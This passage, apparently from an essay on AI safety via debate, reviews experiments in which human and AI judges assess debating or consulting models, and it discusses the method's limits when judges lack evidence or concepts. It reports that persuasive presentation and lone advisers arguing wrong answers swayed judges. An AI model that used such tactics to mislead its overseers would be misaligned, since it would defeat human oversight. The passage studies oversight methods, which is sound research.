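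Julian Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with longer debates. Their debaters were people who could read a story and quote from it, while the judge saw only the quotations and the arguments. Judges chose the correct answer out of two 84% of the time, compared with 74% in *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge can ask questions. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, again about a text the judge could not see. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

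These judges had no strong opinions about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people do have strong opinions. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of them, assessed whether specific claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks block germs. The AI debaters could cite reference sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

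In 140 consultancies, a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had begun with the right one, and about half of those judges changed their minds. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. For sceptical judges, debate was only 4.7 points ahead of consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. The debaters had no hidden text, but they knew more than the judges about the topics, which were ten little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life and supersonic airliners. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, and each person judged only one debate or consultancy. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%,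 while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

Part of the apparently large gain from debate may be recovery from an unlucky start, because those judges began below the 50% expected from guessing. They finished only about nine points ahead of the consultancy group. Combining several judges' verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Among AI judges, debate helped one model significantly, made no clear difference to several others, and made one small model much worse.

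In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They had selected debates that swayed at least one AI judge. Changes in how a side presented its case moved people's verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong.

In the more recent human experiments, judges have usually done better with debate than with a lone adviser, but that is a low standard when the adviser is wrong half the time. A judge who gets 57.6% or even 70.1% of answers right is still much less reliable than the judge in the theorem.

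### A hidden text and a missing concept

In 2018, Irving and colleagues could not easily test debate with systems more capable than people, so they proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for better thinking. In their first trial, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole picture argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels.

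Michael and Khan did much the same with stories. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak, and one debater quotes the line in which the engineer tells him. The quotation gives the judge evidence she lacked, and she understands it at once because she already knows what captains, leaks and warnings are. Someone who did not know what a ship was would get much less from it.

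*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that experiments often use judges who lack decisive evidence. It also notes that a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which used language models as judges, found that debate had smaller advantages over consultancy in mathematics, coding and logic. Carro and colleagues report that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when no text was hidden from the judge.

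Carro's own experiment comes closer to testing a judge who is less capable than the debaters, because neither side had a private document. But its participants could understand the claim that supersonic airliners once carried paying passengers, even if they didn't know whether it was true. None of these experiments tested a human judge who could not form the concepts in the answer.

A judge can sometimes settle a dispute without understanding the concepts in it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about advanced mathematics in which both sides agree that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one forgetful functor, and that left adjoints are unique. One side then denies that there is only one free functor. A judge who has never heard of functors can see that this side is wrong, just as anyone can see that if there is only one mayor, and a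 person can have only one eldest child, then only one person can be the mayor's eldest child.

If the two sides disagree about whether left adjoints are unique, the judge has to know what a left adjoint is, or follow the argument down to definitions she can apply. Many concepts have no such definitions. Barnes and Christiano think experts can often be justifiably confident of an answer without being able to give a layperson an argument she could check in a reasonable time. Experts' concepts let them think in fewer steps, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than any proof.

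Suppose two physicists argue before one of Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds about whether clocks run faster in orbit. They can show her a clock that has been in orbit next to one that stayed on the ground, and she can read both. If they agree about the readings but disagree about which theory explains them, they need another observation for which the theories make different predictions. If there is none she can understand, she can judge only by which physicist sounds more convincing.

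### Two historians and four readers

Debate helps with some of a checker's limits much more than others. Suppose two historians debate Bell's story of Frank Nelson Cole's silent lecture, with the four people who believed it as judges. One defends Bell, and the other says that Cole gave an ordinary talk.

In a debate, the first reader hears the possibility she had missed, which she was always able to understand. Bell's critic has every reason to show the second reader the *Bulletin*, which that reader had never seen. The fourth reader ran out of time, but if one of the historians has read all the letters and diaries, he can show her the letter that matters, and his opponent can object if he quotes it unfairly. The debate won't help her if neither historian knows about that letter, or if both misread it in the same way.

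The third reader is harder to help. The critic can tell him that his twelve books all copied Bell, but he still has to decide how much to believe Bell and how much a printed text reveals about what Cole said aloud. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a debate follows one line of evidence, while many judgements combine several. They suggest that one side could summarise all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works when the parts can be added together, as the counts of primes can, but Irving and colleagues are not sure it works in general. Fodor would have doubted it, since he thought the support for a belief depends on everything else a person believes.

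If McGinn is right about consciousness, humans cannot understand P, the property of the brain that explains it. Two superhuman debaters could break a theory of P into small claims, and a human judge could check whether one claim followed from another or whether a prediction about a brain scan came true. But if the debaters disagreed about whether P explains why anyone feels pain, they could not reduce their disagreement to a point the judge could understand.
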